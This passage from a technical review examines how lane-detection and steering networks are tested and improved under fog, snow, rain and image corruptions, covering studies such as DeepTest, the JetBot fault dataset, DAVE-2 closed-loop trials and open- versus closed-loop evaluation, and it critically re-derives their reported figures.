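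For steering, the relation is that fog should not change the angle much. Requiring exactly the same angle would cause many false alarms, because a car can safely steer a little differently. Tian and colleagues therefore accept the output $\hat{y}'_i$ for a degraded image if

$$(y_i - \hat{y}'_i)^2 \le \lambda \, \text{MSE}_\text{clean},$$

where $y_i$ is the human driver's angle for the original image, $\text{MSE}_\text{clean}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. The old label thus serves for the new image.

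With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 violations, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. Tian and colleagues checked them by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. The counts depend heavily on λ, falling from 9,018 to 2,801 in fog and from 6,133 to 63 in rain as λ rises from 1 to 10.

The rule also allows larger errors from worse networks, because the limit is a multiple of the network's own clean error. Epoch had the highest clean error of the three, so with λ = 5 it could be wrong by almost 18 degrees without a violation. It also had the fewest violations in fog (135, against 4,112 for Rambo), but this doesn't show that it steers best in fog.

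A smaller experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret because it has a matched clean control. Tian and colleagues scored Epoch on the same frames with and without added weather. The mean squared error was 0.10 on the clean frames, 0.13 in rain and 0.18 in fog. Because the frames were otherwise the same, the added fog must have caused the increase. The size of the increase depends on the measure. Fog raised the mean squared error by 80% but its square root, the RMSE, by only 34%.

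PerturbationDrive, the software library by Lambertenghi and colleagues, can also compare a network's output on a degraded image with its output on the clean one. This comparison needs no labels, but it measures change rather than error, so it would not detect the error if a network steered ten degrees too far left on both images.

### How the JetBot study made its images

The JetBot is a small robot built around NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a cheap computer with little memory. Pasandideh and Rettberg drove one around a track to collect 796 colour images (224×224 pixels) for lane following and obstacle detection. They trained a ResNet-18 on undegraded images to predict the horizontal and vertical position of the lane centre.

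They then made degraded images, which they call faults, in three steps:

1. GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, wrote about 10,000 descriptions of things that can go wrong with a camera's view, such as fog, rain on the lens, glare, motion blur or a failing sensor. Each description came with a strength setting.
2. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model like those in HG-Lane, redrew the robot's photographs to match the descriptions. The strength setting determines how much noise it adds to a photograph before removing it, and so how far the result can depart from the original.
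3. CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, compared each result with its description. Pasandideh and Rettberg discarded images that scored below a threshold.

The resulting dataset, VisionFault-350K, has 350,751 images sorted into one folder per fault scenario. The generative models are far too large for the Jetson Nano, so they ran in advance on other hardware, and the robot only looks up the stored results.

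A language model can suggest many more conditions than a fixed list of corruptions contains. However, the dataset's 350,751 images come from 796 photographs, about 440 versions of each. It therefore includes a wide range of faults but only the road scenes the robot originally recorded.

The scenes also differ from public roads. Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg (2026), who used the same dataset in *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection*, describe a robot following a line of black tape on the grey concrete floor of a warehouse. Results for fog in these images can't be carried over to white paint on asphalt.

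### The published results

The network was trained for 150 passes through the data. On normal validation images, R² reached about 0.85, below the team's target of 0.94. The test covered 460 fault scenarios, but the paper gives detailed results only for low light, rain, and a combined group of fog and footprints.

| Test images | R² | RMSE | Within 0.10 | Within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.105 | not given | not given |
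| Mildest fog folder | 0.835 | 0.181 | 44.5% | 75.2% |
| Worst fog folder | 0.755 | 0.209 | 31.0% | 66.2% |
| Range over the three groups | 0.755–0.840 | 0.180–0.209 | 31–45% | 66–75% |

The last two columns give within-tolerance accuracy, with positions on a normalised scale. Errors varied widely from frame to frame. In nine example images with fog, they ranged from 2 to 52 pixels, and the two largest came from frames where fog hid almost all of the line.

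Pasandideh and Rettberg conclude that the network keeps a rough sense of direction but loses fine precision. This is to be expected from a small increase in error. If a network's errors on five clean frames are 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.14, and fog adds 0.04 to each, accuracy within 0.10 falls from 60% to 20%, but accuracy within 0.20 stays at 100%. R² also changes little, because it compares the errors with the spread of the correct positions. The clean figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.27 for those positions, so an error of 0.15 is still fairly small by comparison.

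The published figures cannot show that this happened, though, because the clean values for both tolerances are missing. The 31% indicates a large loss only if the clean figure was much higher. According to the text, most clean errors were below 0.10, so the clean figure would be above 50% and the loss at least 19 points.

The mean distance between predicted and correct points on clean images, 0.125, gives a different estimate of accuracy. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in both directions, about 40% of predictions on clean images are within 0.10 of the correct point and 87% are within 0.20. Accuracy on the worst fog folder would then have fallen by about 9 percentage points at the strict limit and 20 at the loose one. The larger loss would be at the loose limit, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Predictions on the mildest fog folder would have been slightly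 more precise than on the clean images.

### Why the error probably did not double

The 99% is the rise in RMSE from 0.105 to 0.209. If RMSE had doubled on the same set of labels, the mean squared error would have quadrupled and R² would have fallen from 0.85 to about 0.41, but the reported R² is 0.755.

The mismatch can be traced by calculating the variance of the labels, $V$, meaning how widely the correct positions are spread. Since $R^2 = 1 - \text{MSE}/V$,

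$$V = \frac{\text{MSE}}{1 - R^2}.$$

The clean figures give a label variance of 0.011/0.15, or 0.073. The worst fog folder gives 0.209²/0.245, or 0.18, and the mildest gives 0.20. The degraded images reuse the original labels, so fog can't change their variance. The fog figures give a variance about two and a half times as large as the clean figures do, so the clean and fault figures were calculated differently or came from very different frames.

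A likely explanation is that the clean RMSE is an average for one coordinate, while the fault RMSE combines both. A root-mean-square distance is never smaller than the mean distance, which is 0.125 here, so the clean RMSE of 0.105 can't be the error in both coordinates together. If it is the error in one, the combined value is 0.105 × √2, or about 0.148. Relative to that value, the RMSE is 22% higher in the mildest fog folder and 41% higher in the worst.

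The factor of two in the mean squared error could also come from the loss function. The network was trained with the smooth L1 loss, which in its usual form is half the squared error when errors are small. Yet the paper gives about 0.011 for both the validation loss and the mean squared error. If the reported mean squared error is really the loss, the true clean RMSE is again 0.148, and the rise is the same.

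R² has no units, so it gives a rough check that doesn't depend on either explanation. If the labels of the clean and foggy images have the same variance, the RMSE is proportional to the square root of 1 − R².

| Basis of the comparison | Rise in the mildest fog folder | Rise in the worst fog folder |
|---|---|---|
| Published clean RMSE (0.105) | 72% | 99% |
| Reconstructed clean RMSE (0.148) | 22% | 41% |
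| R² only | 5% | 28% |

The lower two rows are reconstructions from rounded figures, and they don't agree completely. Only the original predictions could confirm them. Even after the correction, the fault folders have a label variance of 0.09 to 0.10, somewhat above the clean 0.073, so their mix of frames probably differs from the validation set's. In both reconstructions, though, the rise in the worst folder is far below 99%.

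### What the fault images may contain

Even a correctly calculated rise in error might not be due to fog. Stable Diffusion, like other diffusion models, can move the line away from its label. The CLIP filter doesn't catch this error because it compares the image with the description of the fault. A foggy image with the line 30 pixels too far left matches the words "dense fog" as well as one with the line in the right place.

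The road-shape check by Baresi and colleagues addresses this problem more directly because it compares each generated image with its original. They tested it against human judgement on 87 pairs of images. It accepted 3 images in which people saw a different road and rejected 16 in which people saw the same road. A tester could adapt the check to a tape line, although it might still miss small sideways shifts.

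The fault names also don't reliably indicate severity. The folder with the worst score is called "slight fog", and another fog folder was among the mildest. The names come from the language model's descriptions, not from measurements of how much of the line is still visible.

Chance could explain much of the difference between folders. Pasandideh and colleagues give 129 images per folder for this dataset, so an accuracy near 38% has a standard error of about 4 points. If ten folders were equally difficult but contained different frames, the best and worst would typically be about 13 points apart, close to the gap between 31.0% and 44.5%. Picking the worst of many folders as the headline result therefore exaggerates the effect of that folder's fault, even if every calculation is correct.

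The loss of accuracy could also be much larger than it appears, because the paper doesn't say whether the fault images come from frames that the network trained on. The network's training loss fell below 0.001, less than a tenth of the validation loss, so it fit those frames almost perfectly. If the foggy images are versions of them, the right baseline is an RMSE of under 0.05 rather than 0.105 or 0.148, and fog raised the error several times. The origin of the frames is hard to trace because the two papers on this dataset give different numbers of source photographs, 796 and 1,489.

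### What survives, and the control that was missing

The fault images lowered the network's R² below its clean value in every folder shown, and the gap of nearly 0.1 in the worst folders is too large to be a rounding effect. The results also support the broader conclusion that a clean score of 0.85 is not enough to establish robustness. They do not support the claims that the error doubled, that the faults can be ranked from mild to severe, or that fine precision suffered most.

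A matched clean control would have settled most of these questions with little extra work. For each fault folder, the tester scores the original versions of the same frames with the same code. The clean and faulty sets then have the same label variance and are scored with the same formulas. Each frame is also compared with its own original, so an unusually difficult set of frames no longer makes a fault look severe. If the frames come from the training data, the clean score will be suspiciously good, which exposes the problem. For generated images, the tester also needs the extra control suggested for HG-Lane, the same frames redrawn without a fault.

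A clean-image control can also show that a degradation does hardly any harm. *A Deep Learning Approach for Robust Corridor Following* (2019) tested a network that steers a robot along corridors and reported an R² of 88.3% on clean images, 88.0% with motion blur, 88.3% with Gaussian blur and 88.6% with JPEG compression. Without the clean-image figure, a reader might have blamed blur for the 12% shortfall, nearly all of which was also present on clean images.

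The same precaution applies to driving trials. In one by Zhang and colleagues, a JetBot completed only 80% of its runs even without environmental illusions, so the illusions can't have caused every failure in the runs that had them.

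## Testing whether the vehicle stays in its lane

An open-loop test runs a network on recorded images, so a wrong steering command has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the network drives a simulated or real vehicle, and its steering commands affect what the camera records next. A network with a small average error on recorded images can still steer a car out of its lane, and one with a larger error may drive well, depending on whether the errors add up and whether the network can recover from them.

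### How a small steering error becomes a lane departure

Suppose a car is on a straight road and its network outputs a curvature of 0.001 per metre instead of 0. This is a very gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre, and the error is only a twentieth of the correct output for a 50-metre bend. If the error κ stays constant, the car moves sideways over a distance $s$ by about

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\, s^2.$$

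A car 2.13 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.735 metres of space on each side. With κ = 0.001 per metre, it touches the line after about 38 metres, or 1.3 seconds at 30 m/s.

If the error has the same size but a random direction in each frame, the errors largely cancel at 30 frames per second, with the car travelling one metre per frame.

| Error of 0.001 per metre | Mean absolute error | Typical sideways movement after 38 m |
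|---|---|---|
| Always to the right | 0.001 | 73 cm |
| Random direction in each frame | 0.001 | 14 cm |
| Alternating right and left | 0.001 | 2 cm |

An open-loop test that reports only the mean absolute error or the RMSE gives all three networks the same score. Degraded images can cause errors that persist across frames or errors that tend to cancel out. Fog looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so an error it causes will probably persist. Sensor noise is new in every frame, so more of its effect should cancel out.

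The table leaves out recovery, such as steering left when the network detects that the car is too far right. Suppose the network steers towards the lane centre 20 metres ahead, but with the same constant error of 0.001. The car then drifts only until the correction balances the error, at an offset of ½ × 0.001 × 20², or 0.2 metres, which is well inside the lane.

A car that has drifted can recover only if the network still finds the lane correctly from the new position, which is why the DAVE-2 team added side-camera views to the training images. A network trained without these views may make a larger error once the car has drifted, which moves the car further off-centre and makes the next view less like the training images. Fog can make this worse by hiding the markings that show the car is off-centre. A recording of a human driving well has few off-centre views, so a test on it may never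 reveal the problem.

### DAVE-2 on ten roads in two simulators

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested DAVE-2 in closed loop with the image corruptions from PerturbationDrive. Their version controls the throttle as well as the steering. They trained it on human driving in two simulators, one from Udacity and one for Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car. In each simulator, it then drove ten roads, from straight to very winding, at five intensities of each corruption, for a total of 50 runs per corruption.

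A run fails if the car leaves its lane ("out of road") or has not finished after 200 seconds ("out of time"). Without corruption, DAVE-2 completed all ten roads in both simulators.

| Corruption | Udacity: success | Out of road / out of time | Donkey Car: success | Out of road / out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 35 / 0 | 96% | 2 / 0 |
| Fog | 54% | 23 / 0 | 90% | 5 / 0 |
| Motion blur | 84% | 0 / 8 | 94% | 3 / 0 |
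| Gaussian noise | 86% | 2 / 5 | 98% | 0 / 1 |
| Contrast | 90% | 4 / 1 | 52% | 17 / 7 |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 11 / 5 | 46% | 0 / 27 |

The 54% success rate in fog is an average over five intensities, and success probably drops suddenly as the fog thickens. The paper also reports what it calls a standard deviation for each corruption, but the value for fog is 228, which is impossible for percentages. The values do match ten times the variance of the number of roads completed at each intensity. If that is what they are, the 27 successful runs in fog can only be split across the five intensities as 10, 10, 6, 1 and 0 roads. The car presumably completed every road at the two mildest levels and none at the strongest. The same calculation for snow implies that the car did not complete all ten roads at any intensity.

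Lambertenghi and colleagues think the two simulators give such different results mainly because of vehicle dynamics, or how a car responds to commands. Udacity's simulator calculates the car's motion from the friction between its wheels and the road. Donkey Car's uses a simpler kinematic model, which works out the next position directly from the commands and the current motion. Because of this difference, the same wrong command can have different consequences in each simulator.

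Dynamics can't easily explain everything, though. If Donkey Car were just easier to keep on the road, it should also do better with altered contrast, but its success rate there is 38 points lower. The networks also trained on images of different simulated worlds, so they may have learned to rely on different cues. An experiment that changed only the vehicle model could separate these explanations. Until someone runs it, a success rate from one simulator is weak evidence of how well a network would drive in another simulator, let alone in a real car.

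The two failure types also help identify the fault. Most road departures came from steering errors, while timeouts suggest a throttle problem. With increased saturation in Donkey Car, for example, all 27 failures were timeouts. A test that scored only steering error would miss a car that stays in its lane but drives too slowly.

Throttle errors may also contribute to road departures. In Udacity, successful runs took 97 seconds on average without corruption but 33 seconds in snow. At three times the speed, a constant curvature error moves a car sideways nine times as far in the same time. Runs with Poisson noise, another kind of random pixel noise, took 50 seconds and all succeeded, so speed alone did not cause failures. The times need some caution because the successful runs in snow may have been on the easier roads, and because the printed average for successful runs under two other corruptions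 is longer than the 200-second limit.

A car can complete a run successfully and still drive poorly. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured jitter, which is how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, relative to the lane width. With Gaussian noise in Udacity, 86% of runs succeeded, but jitter in those runs rose from 2.8% to 44.8%, a difference a passenger would notice.

In closed-loop tests, the software has to corrupt each frame while the car is moving. If this takes too long, the network's commands arrive late, and the car may crash because of the delay rather than the corrupted image. Lambertenghi and colleagues timed every corruption beforehand and set a limit of 33.3 milliseconds, the time between frames at 30 frames per second. They dropped zoom blur, which took 95.6 milliseconds.

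Running every combination of road, corruption and intensity is slow. The 2026 version of PerturbationDrive by Leonhard and colleagues can raise the intensity step by step and move on to the next corruption as soon as the car fails. This saves time and gives the level at which failure begins, but it assumes that the car would also fail at every higher level. The software can also search for combinations of road and corruption that cause failures, which is a good way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate in such a search is not an estimate of how often the car would fail in ordinary use.

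### Simulated weather on unfamiliar roads

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested DAVE-2 in weather and light that the Udacity simulator itself generates. They trained the network on driving by a conventional controller that follows known waypoints, then tested it on new roads, some very different from the training roads. The results below are for the network before it was trained on corrupted images. That training later raised its success rate in every condition.

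| Condition | Printed success rate | Failures | Roads completed, if there were 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 5 | 9 |
| Dawn | 57% | 6 | 8 |
| Dark/overcast | 5% | 7 | 7 |
| Rain | 42% | 8 | 6 |
| Snow | 35% | 9 | 5 |
| Moonshine | 21% | 11 | 3 |
| Starry | 21% | 11 | 3 |
| Fog | 14% | 12 | 2 |

The paper reports 15 roads, but its printed success rates fit 14, except for the 5% in dark/overcast conditions. That condition had seven failures, which on 14 roads gives a success rate of 50%, so the 5% is probably a misprint. A misprint would affect the paper's largest improvement from further training, 80 points in this condition, because that improvement is measured from the 5%.

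The row for normal conditions is the baseline for the others, because DAVE-2 failed on five roads even in good weather. Fog added seven failures, and snow added four. Quoting the 14% alone would attribute all twelve failures in fog to the fog itself.

Fog did more harm than snow in this test, the reverse of the result in the test with image corruptions. The reversal could have several causes, because the two tests used different roads and differently trained networks, and the fog and snow results here differ by only three roads. Still, it is a reason not to assume that snow added by a formula will produce the same ranking of networks or conditions as a simulator's snow.

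### OpenPilot and environmental illusions

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used in real cars, on the simulated environmental illusions of LanEvil++. They chose eight scenes, two from each group of illusions, and repeated each scene five times. OpenPilot started 5 to 10 metres before the illusion, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour (20 m/s).

An illusion counted as successful if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. With road damage, this happened in 92.31% of frames. The rate rose for every group of illusions as the drive went on, as one would expect if errors accumulate. In the scene with tyre marks, the car eventually hit a wall.

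The 92% does not mean that OpenPilot left its lane 92% of the time, because a car can cross the 0.285-metre threshold and still be in its lane. The car from the earlier example would touch the line after drifting 0.285 metres sideways only if the lane were 2.7 metres wide. In a 3.6-metre lane, it would still have 45 centimetres to spare. At 20 m/s, a constant curvature error of only about 0.00023 per metre is enough to cross the threshold.

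The account of the OpenPilot trials also gives no rate for the same scenes without illusions, so some of the deviations counted in the 92% may have happened anyway. Zhang and colleagues do report both rates for LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model. They were 77.5% with illusions and 11.25% without. This is much stronger evidence that the illusions caused the deviations, although it concerns a different system. For OpenPilot, the collision is the clearest evidence of a serious failure.

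### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Several studies have compared open-loop and closed-loop results for the same networks. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks and had them drive to destinations in CARLA, in a town and weather absent from training. They then correlated the networks' success rates with their errors on recorded images, using only the better half of the networks, which is the comparison a developer usually faces.

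The correlation between mean squared error and driving success was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Mean absolute error, which gives less weight to rare large errors, reached 0.61. A simpler measure, how often the network and the driver disagree on whether to steer left, right or straight on, reached 0.65.

Two networks in the study had similar errors on recorded images, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trials. The one that crashed typically turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake like this hardly affects the average error over thousands of frames.

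Changing the recordings improved the correlation more than changing the error formula did. When Codevilla and colleagues added recordings with deliberately disturbed steering, the correlation for mean squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.54. With images from two side cameras, it rose to 0.77. This supports the explanation that off-centre views matter. Adding up the signed errors over several frames did not improve the correlation, even though it should detect a constant drift. One possible reason is that the recorded car never drifts, so the sum leaves out how the network responds once the car is off-centre.

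These networks drove through a city with other traffic, so their failures include wrong turns and collisions as well as lane departures. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) studied only lane keeping. They tested three steering networks from the Udacity competition (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda), each on 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads and weather.

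The open-loop test used images from a drive along the correct path and allowed an average steering error of up to 2.5 degrees. The closed-loop test allowed the car to move up to about one metre from the lane centre. The counts below combine the results for the three networks.

| | Stayed within about 1 m | Went further |
|---|---|---|
| Passed open-loop test | 44 | 150 |
| Failed open-loop test | 2 | 74 |

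The open-loop test on images and the closed-loop driving test disagreed in 152 of 270 cases, and in 150 of those the network passed on images but failed at driving. A failed open-loop test was a reliable warning, since 74 of 76 such cases also failed in closed loop. Passing on images was very weak evidence that the car would drive well, because the cars still failed in 77% of those cases, compared with 83% of all cases. In one scenario the steering error stayed below one degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

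Part of this disagreement may come from a lenient open-loop limit. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees as the error that moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This is correct for a car that points 2.5 degrees off course and drives straight. But if a car with 2.7 metres between its axles has its front wheels 2.5 degrees off, it keeps turning and moves about four metres sideways in the same time. They say that halving the limit changes the counts but not their conclusion. The networks also already drove poorly in this simulator, so almost any test that passed many of them would have disagreed with the driving results.

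### Does looking just before the failure close the gap?

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated an earlier version of the experiment, from *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and offered another explanation. They suspected that averaging over a whole drive hides the errors that matter. If a car drives well for a minute and then steers off the road in three seconds, the average error stays low.

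One study ran the Autumn and Chauffeur networks on an 11-metre track, with both a simulated and a physical Donkey Car. It applied image corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich while the car was moving to cause failures. For each network and each car, it compared 18 runs that ended off the road with 18 clean runs that did not. It measured the steering error only over the last three seconds before the car left the road. Since nobody had recorded the correct steering for these images, it used the label of the most similar image in the training data.

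With this method, the open-loop and closed-loop results agreed in 94% of simulated cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% and 86% of cases, respectively. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over the whole drive instead of using the three-second window, the open-loop test missed 20 of the 36 simulated failures, up from two.

These results show that large steering errors usually come just before a failure, but they do not show that an open-loop test can predict failures, because the tester has to know when the car left the road to choose the window. The images also came from the failing drive itself, so they included the off-centre views that ordinary recordings lack. Clean runs are also fairly easy to tell apart from failed ones, and a harder test would include corrupted runs in which the car stayed on the track.

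Large errors could also be harmless on the physical car. In 9 of 36 clean runs, the average error exceeded the limit, but the car drove safely. Sometimes the error arose because the network turned into a bend slightly earlier than the human driver.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025), the most recent large comparison, found weaker correlations than Codevilla and colleagues had in 2018. It tested 82 variants of a driving network on longer and more difficult routes in CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. The left-right-straight measure, which had reached 0.65 in the earlier study, had a correlation of only 0.22 with this score. The best of the established measures reached about 0.61.

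Aich and colleagues raised this to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they run the network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and calculate how much the outputs vary. Using several separately trained networks instead gave 0.80. The approach looks promising for degraded images, where uncertainty often matters most, but the study did not test it on fog or snow specifically. The method also combines several error measures with optimised weights, so the results need to be confirmed on other networks. In outdoor trials with a small real car, ordinary mean absolute error correlated better with the driving score than the new measure did.

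### What open-loop tests are still good for

Open-loop tests take far less time than closed-loop simulations. One of Ul Haq's scenarios took up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate, and more than 700 of them took about 350 hours. A fast lane detector could run the full corruption test on CULane in under three hours. Ul Haq and colleagues tried to save simulation time by finding conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which the open-loop result would be enough. None of the rules they found predicted whether the open-loop and closed-loop results would agree with more than 71% accuracy.

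Recorded tests can also use real photographs, whereas a simulator may cause failures that would not happen on a real road. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with real ones that had similar steering. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on the two versions differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs. For Chauffeur this was true of only 66%, and in the other pairs its error was always larger on the simulated images. If Chauffeur leaves its lane in simulated fog, the graphics may be part of the cause.

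The third advantage is repeatability. Every network receives the same frames, so differences in the vehicle's path or the simulator's timing can't affect a comparison between two versions. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this repeatability to reproduce failures of the planning module, the part of a driving system that chooses the path. It records the module's inputs during simulated drives and replays them later. The replays detected the same 658 collision failures every time and cut reproduction time by 44% to 78%, although the simulator had to find those failures first.

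It is therefore sensible to run the open-loop test first, reject networks that fail it badly, and simulate only the rest. The recordings should include side-camera views or deliberately disturbed driving, with the same fog or blur added as in the centred images. Otherwise the test measures how well the network steers in fog only when the car is already correctly positioned in its lane.

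## Improving the network

Once tests have found the conditions in which a network fails, developers can try to fix it. They usually start by adding degraded images to the training set, because this requires no new hardware or extra computing in the vehicle. They can also clean each image before the network processes it, change the network's design, let the network adapt during use, or add other cues and sensors. The measured gains range from zero to more than 30 points, but the test methods probably inflated some of the largest.

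### Training on images of bad weather

This idea predates today's image generators. Gamerdinger and colleagues trace it to a 2019 study in which Volk and colleagues made object detectors more robust by adding synthetic rain to the training images. In 2022, Nie and colleagues made a foggy lane dataset from ordinary photographs, and their method inspired the method used to create FoggyCULane.

Training on degraded images works because the labels stay the same as the images get worse. Shortcuts that work only in clear weather cause errors during training, so the network has to learn features that are still detectable in fog or snow.

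To measure the gain for a small CLRNet, Zhao and colleagues trained one copy on 24,000 normal images and another on 24,000 images divided equally between normal conditions and HG-Lane's five generated ones. The scores are F1@50.

| Test images | Trained on normal images only | Trained on all six conditions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.3 | 91.6 | 4.4 |
| Snow | 51.8 | 84.9 | 33.1 |
| Night | 62.7 | 91.6 | 28.9 |
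| Fog | 58.3 | 85.4 | 27.1 |
| Dusk | 75.6 | 92.0 | 16.4 |
| Rain | 71.5 | 85.3 | 13.8 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger gain in snow, 38.8 points, because it uses a network trained on only 4,000 normal images as the baseline. The comparison with equal numbers of training images is fairer.

Even these gains probably overstate the benefit on real roads, because the same generator made the training and test images. After training on generated images, CLRNet does as well on generated night images as on normal ones. But on the real CULane test set, it scores 18 points lower at night than in normal conditions, even when trained on all of CULane. HG-Lane's method is designed to preserve the lane markings, so its night images may lack much of what makes real night driving difficult.

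The gain on normal images is also surprising, because the second network was trained on only a sixth as many of them as the first but scored 4.4 points higher. Varied training images can improve a network in general, but leakage is another possible cause. If one version of a street scene was in the training set and another in the test set, the network could have memorised where the lanes were. Zhao and colleagues give the proportions of the split but do not say whether they kept all versions of a scene together.

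A developer can avoid both problems by assigning whole drives to training or testing before adding synthetic weather to the images, and by testing on fog or snow made with a different method from the one used for training.

### Fine-tuning a steering network on corrupted drives

Lambertenghi and colleagues used different methods to create the training and test conditions. They fine-tuned DAVE-2 on formula-based corruptions and tested it in weather generated by the Udacity simulator.

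DAVE-2 first drove two new, randomly generated roads while the software corrupted its camera images at five intensities. The controller that had produced the original training data recorded the correct steering and throttle for every frame without controlling the car. DAVE-2 then trained on these recordings for a single pass.

The table gives the number of roads completed, again assuming 14 test roads, and the jitter on successful runs, a measure of unsteady driving.

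| Condition | Roads before | Roads after | Jitter before | Jitter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 | 11 | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Dawn | 8 | 9 | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Dark/overcast | 7 | 12 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Rain | 6 | 11 | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Snow | 5 | 11 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Moonshine | 3 | 11 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Starry | 3 | 11 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Fog | 2 | 8 | 4.2% | 3.9% |

In fog, the success rate rose from 14% to 57%. The printed figures show a gain of 80 points in dark/overcast conditions, but they probably contain a misprint, and correcting it lowers the gain to about 36 points.

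The corrupted images may not explain all of the improvement, because success in normal conditions also rose, from 64% to 78%. Besides the corruptions, the fine-tuning added two new roads and off-centre views, which arose because DAVE-2 was driving badly while the controller recorded the right response. Off-centre views help in any weather. Separating these causes would have required another copy of DAVE-2, fine-tuned in the same way on the same two roads but with clean images.

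The results still suggest that the corruptions helped. Before fine-tuning, the car completed between three and six fewer roads in rain, snow, moonshine and starlight than in normal conditions. After fine-tuning, it completed no fewer. A general improvement in driving would not necessarily have removed this difference. In fog, the car still completed three fewer roads than in normal conditions, compared with seven fewer before fine-tuning.

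The main drawback of fine-tuning is less steady driving. Jitter rose in every condition except fog, and in normal conditions it more than doubled, from 2.3% to 5.2%. Some of this increase could come from the two harder roads that only the fine-tuned network completes. But the car probably became less steady on the other nine roads too, because if jitter there had stayed at 2.3%, it would have had to average about 18% on the two new roads to produce the overall figure.

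This method is easy to use in a simulator, where a controller that follows known waypoints can supply the correct commands. On a real road, those commands would have to come from a human driver or a very accurate positioning system, and letting a failing network steer would be dangerous.

### Mixing distracting patches into clean images

Weather images do not teach a detector to ignore a tyre mark or the shadow of a fence. For these environmental illusions, Zhang and colleagues developed AAM++ (Attention Area Mixing), which changes parts of the training images:

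1. Find the hard images, those on which the detector's accuracy is below the average for the dataset.
2. Compute an attention map for each, showing which areas most influence the detector, and mark the areas of very high and very low attention.
3. Cut out the marked areas that overlap little with the true lanes. A high-attention patch of this kind contains something that distracts the detector.
4. Blend these patches into other training images. High-attention patches go onto parts of the lanes that receive little attention, and low-attention patches go onto parts that receive a lot.

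The detector then has to find lanes despite the distractions and with some of the evidence it relies on most covered. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two detectors, LaneATT and UFLD. It raised accuracy on images with illusions by an average of 4.23 points, compared with 1.24 points for five common alternatives, such as covering random rectangles or blending whole images. The illusions had lowered both detectors' accuracy by about 4.9 points, so the gain was almost as large as the loss.

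That gain does not mean AAM++ removed almost all the damage, because a detector that had improved equally on clean images would show it too. For vision-language driving models, Zhang and colleagues combined AAM++ with a learned text prefix that directs the model's attention to the road. The combination raised scores by 3.82%, but the illusions had lowered the two tested models' scores by only about 1.9 points from a base of roughly 74. At least part of the gain must therefore have come from something other than resisting illusions.

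AAM++ is not a substitute for weather training. On snow and Gaussian blur, its lead over the alternatives was only 1 to 2 points.

### Cleaning the image before detection

A developer who cannot retrain the detector can put a second network in front of it to remove rain, snow or fog from each image. Zhao and colleagues tried six such methods on real photographs, 200 for each kind of weather. The detector was a CLRNet trained on ordinary CULane images.

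| Weather | Cleaning method | F1@50 without cleaning | F1@50 with cleaning | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | EfficientDeRain | 74.8 | 74.8 | 4.8 ms |
| Rain | NeRD-Rain | 74.8 | 74.9 | 9.2 ms |
| Snow | DeSnowNet | 35.4 | 35.2 | 10.2 ms |
| Snow | HDCW-Net | 35.4 | 37.2 | 6.3 ms |
| Fog | NLD | 50.0 | 51.6 | 5.1 ms |
| Fog | GFN | 50.0 | 53.2 | 7.4 ms |

The changes range from −0.2 to +3.2 points, and with so few photographs the smaller ones could be due to chance. Training instead on HG-Lane's images raised the scores on the same photographs to 77.6 in rain, 55.7 in snow and 65.6 in fog.

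The fog formula shows why cleaning gains so little. A perfect dehazing method would know the transmission $t$ and the fog's brightness $A$ at every pixel and could recover the clear image:

$$J = \frac{I - A(1-t)}{t}.$$

Dividing by $t$ restores the contrast but multiplies the camera's noise by the same factor, so the marking stands out from the noise no better than before. In the earlier example, a marking 50 metres away had a contrast of 27 grey levels in fog, down from 120 in clear air. Dehazing multiplies the contrast by about 4.5, which restores it to 120, but it also raises noise of 2 grey levels to 9. At 100 metres the factor is 20, so the same noise reaches 40 grey levels.

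Cleaning an image can therefore help mainly by making it look more like the detector's training images, and it often does so only partly. Zhao and colleagues observe that the methods remove some streaks, haze and flakes but leave the scene recognisably rainy, foggy or snowy. For example, removing falling flakes does not clear the snow from the road.

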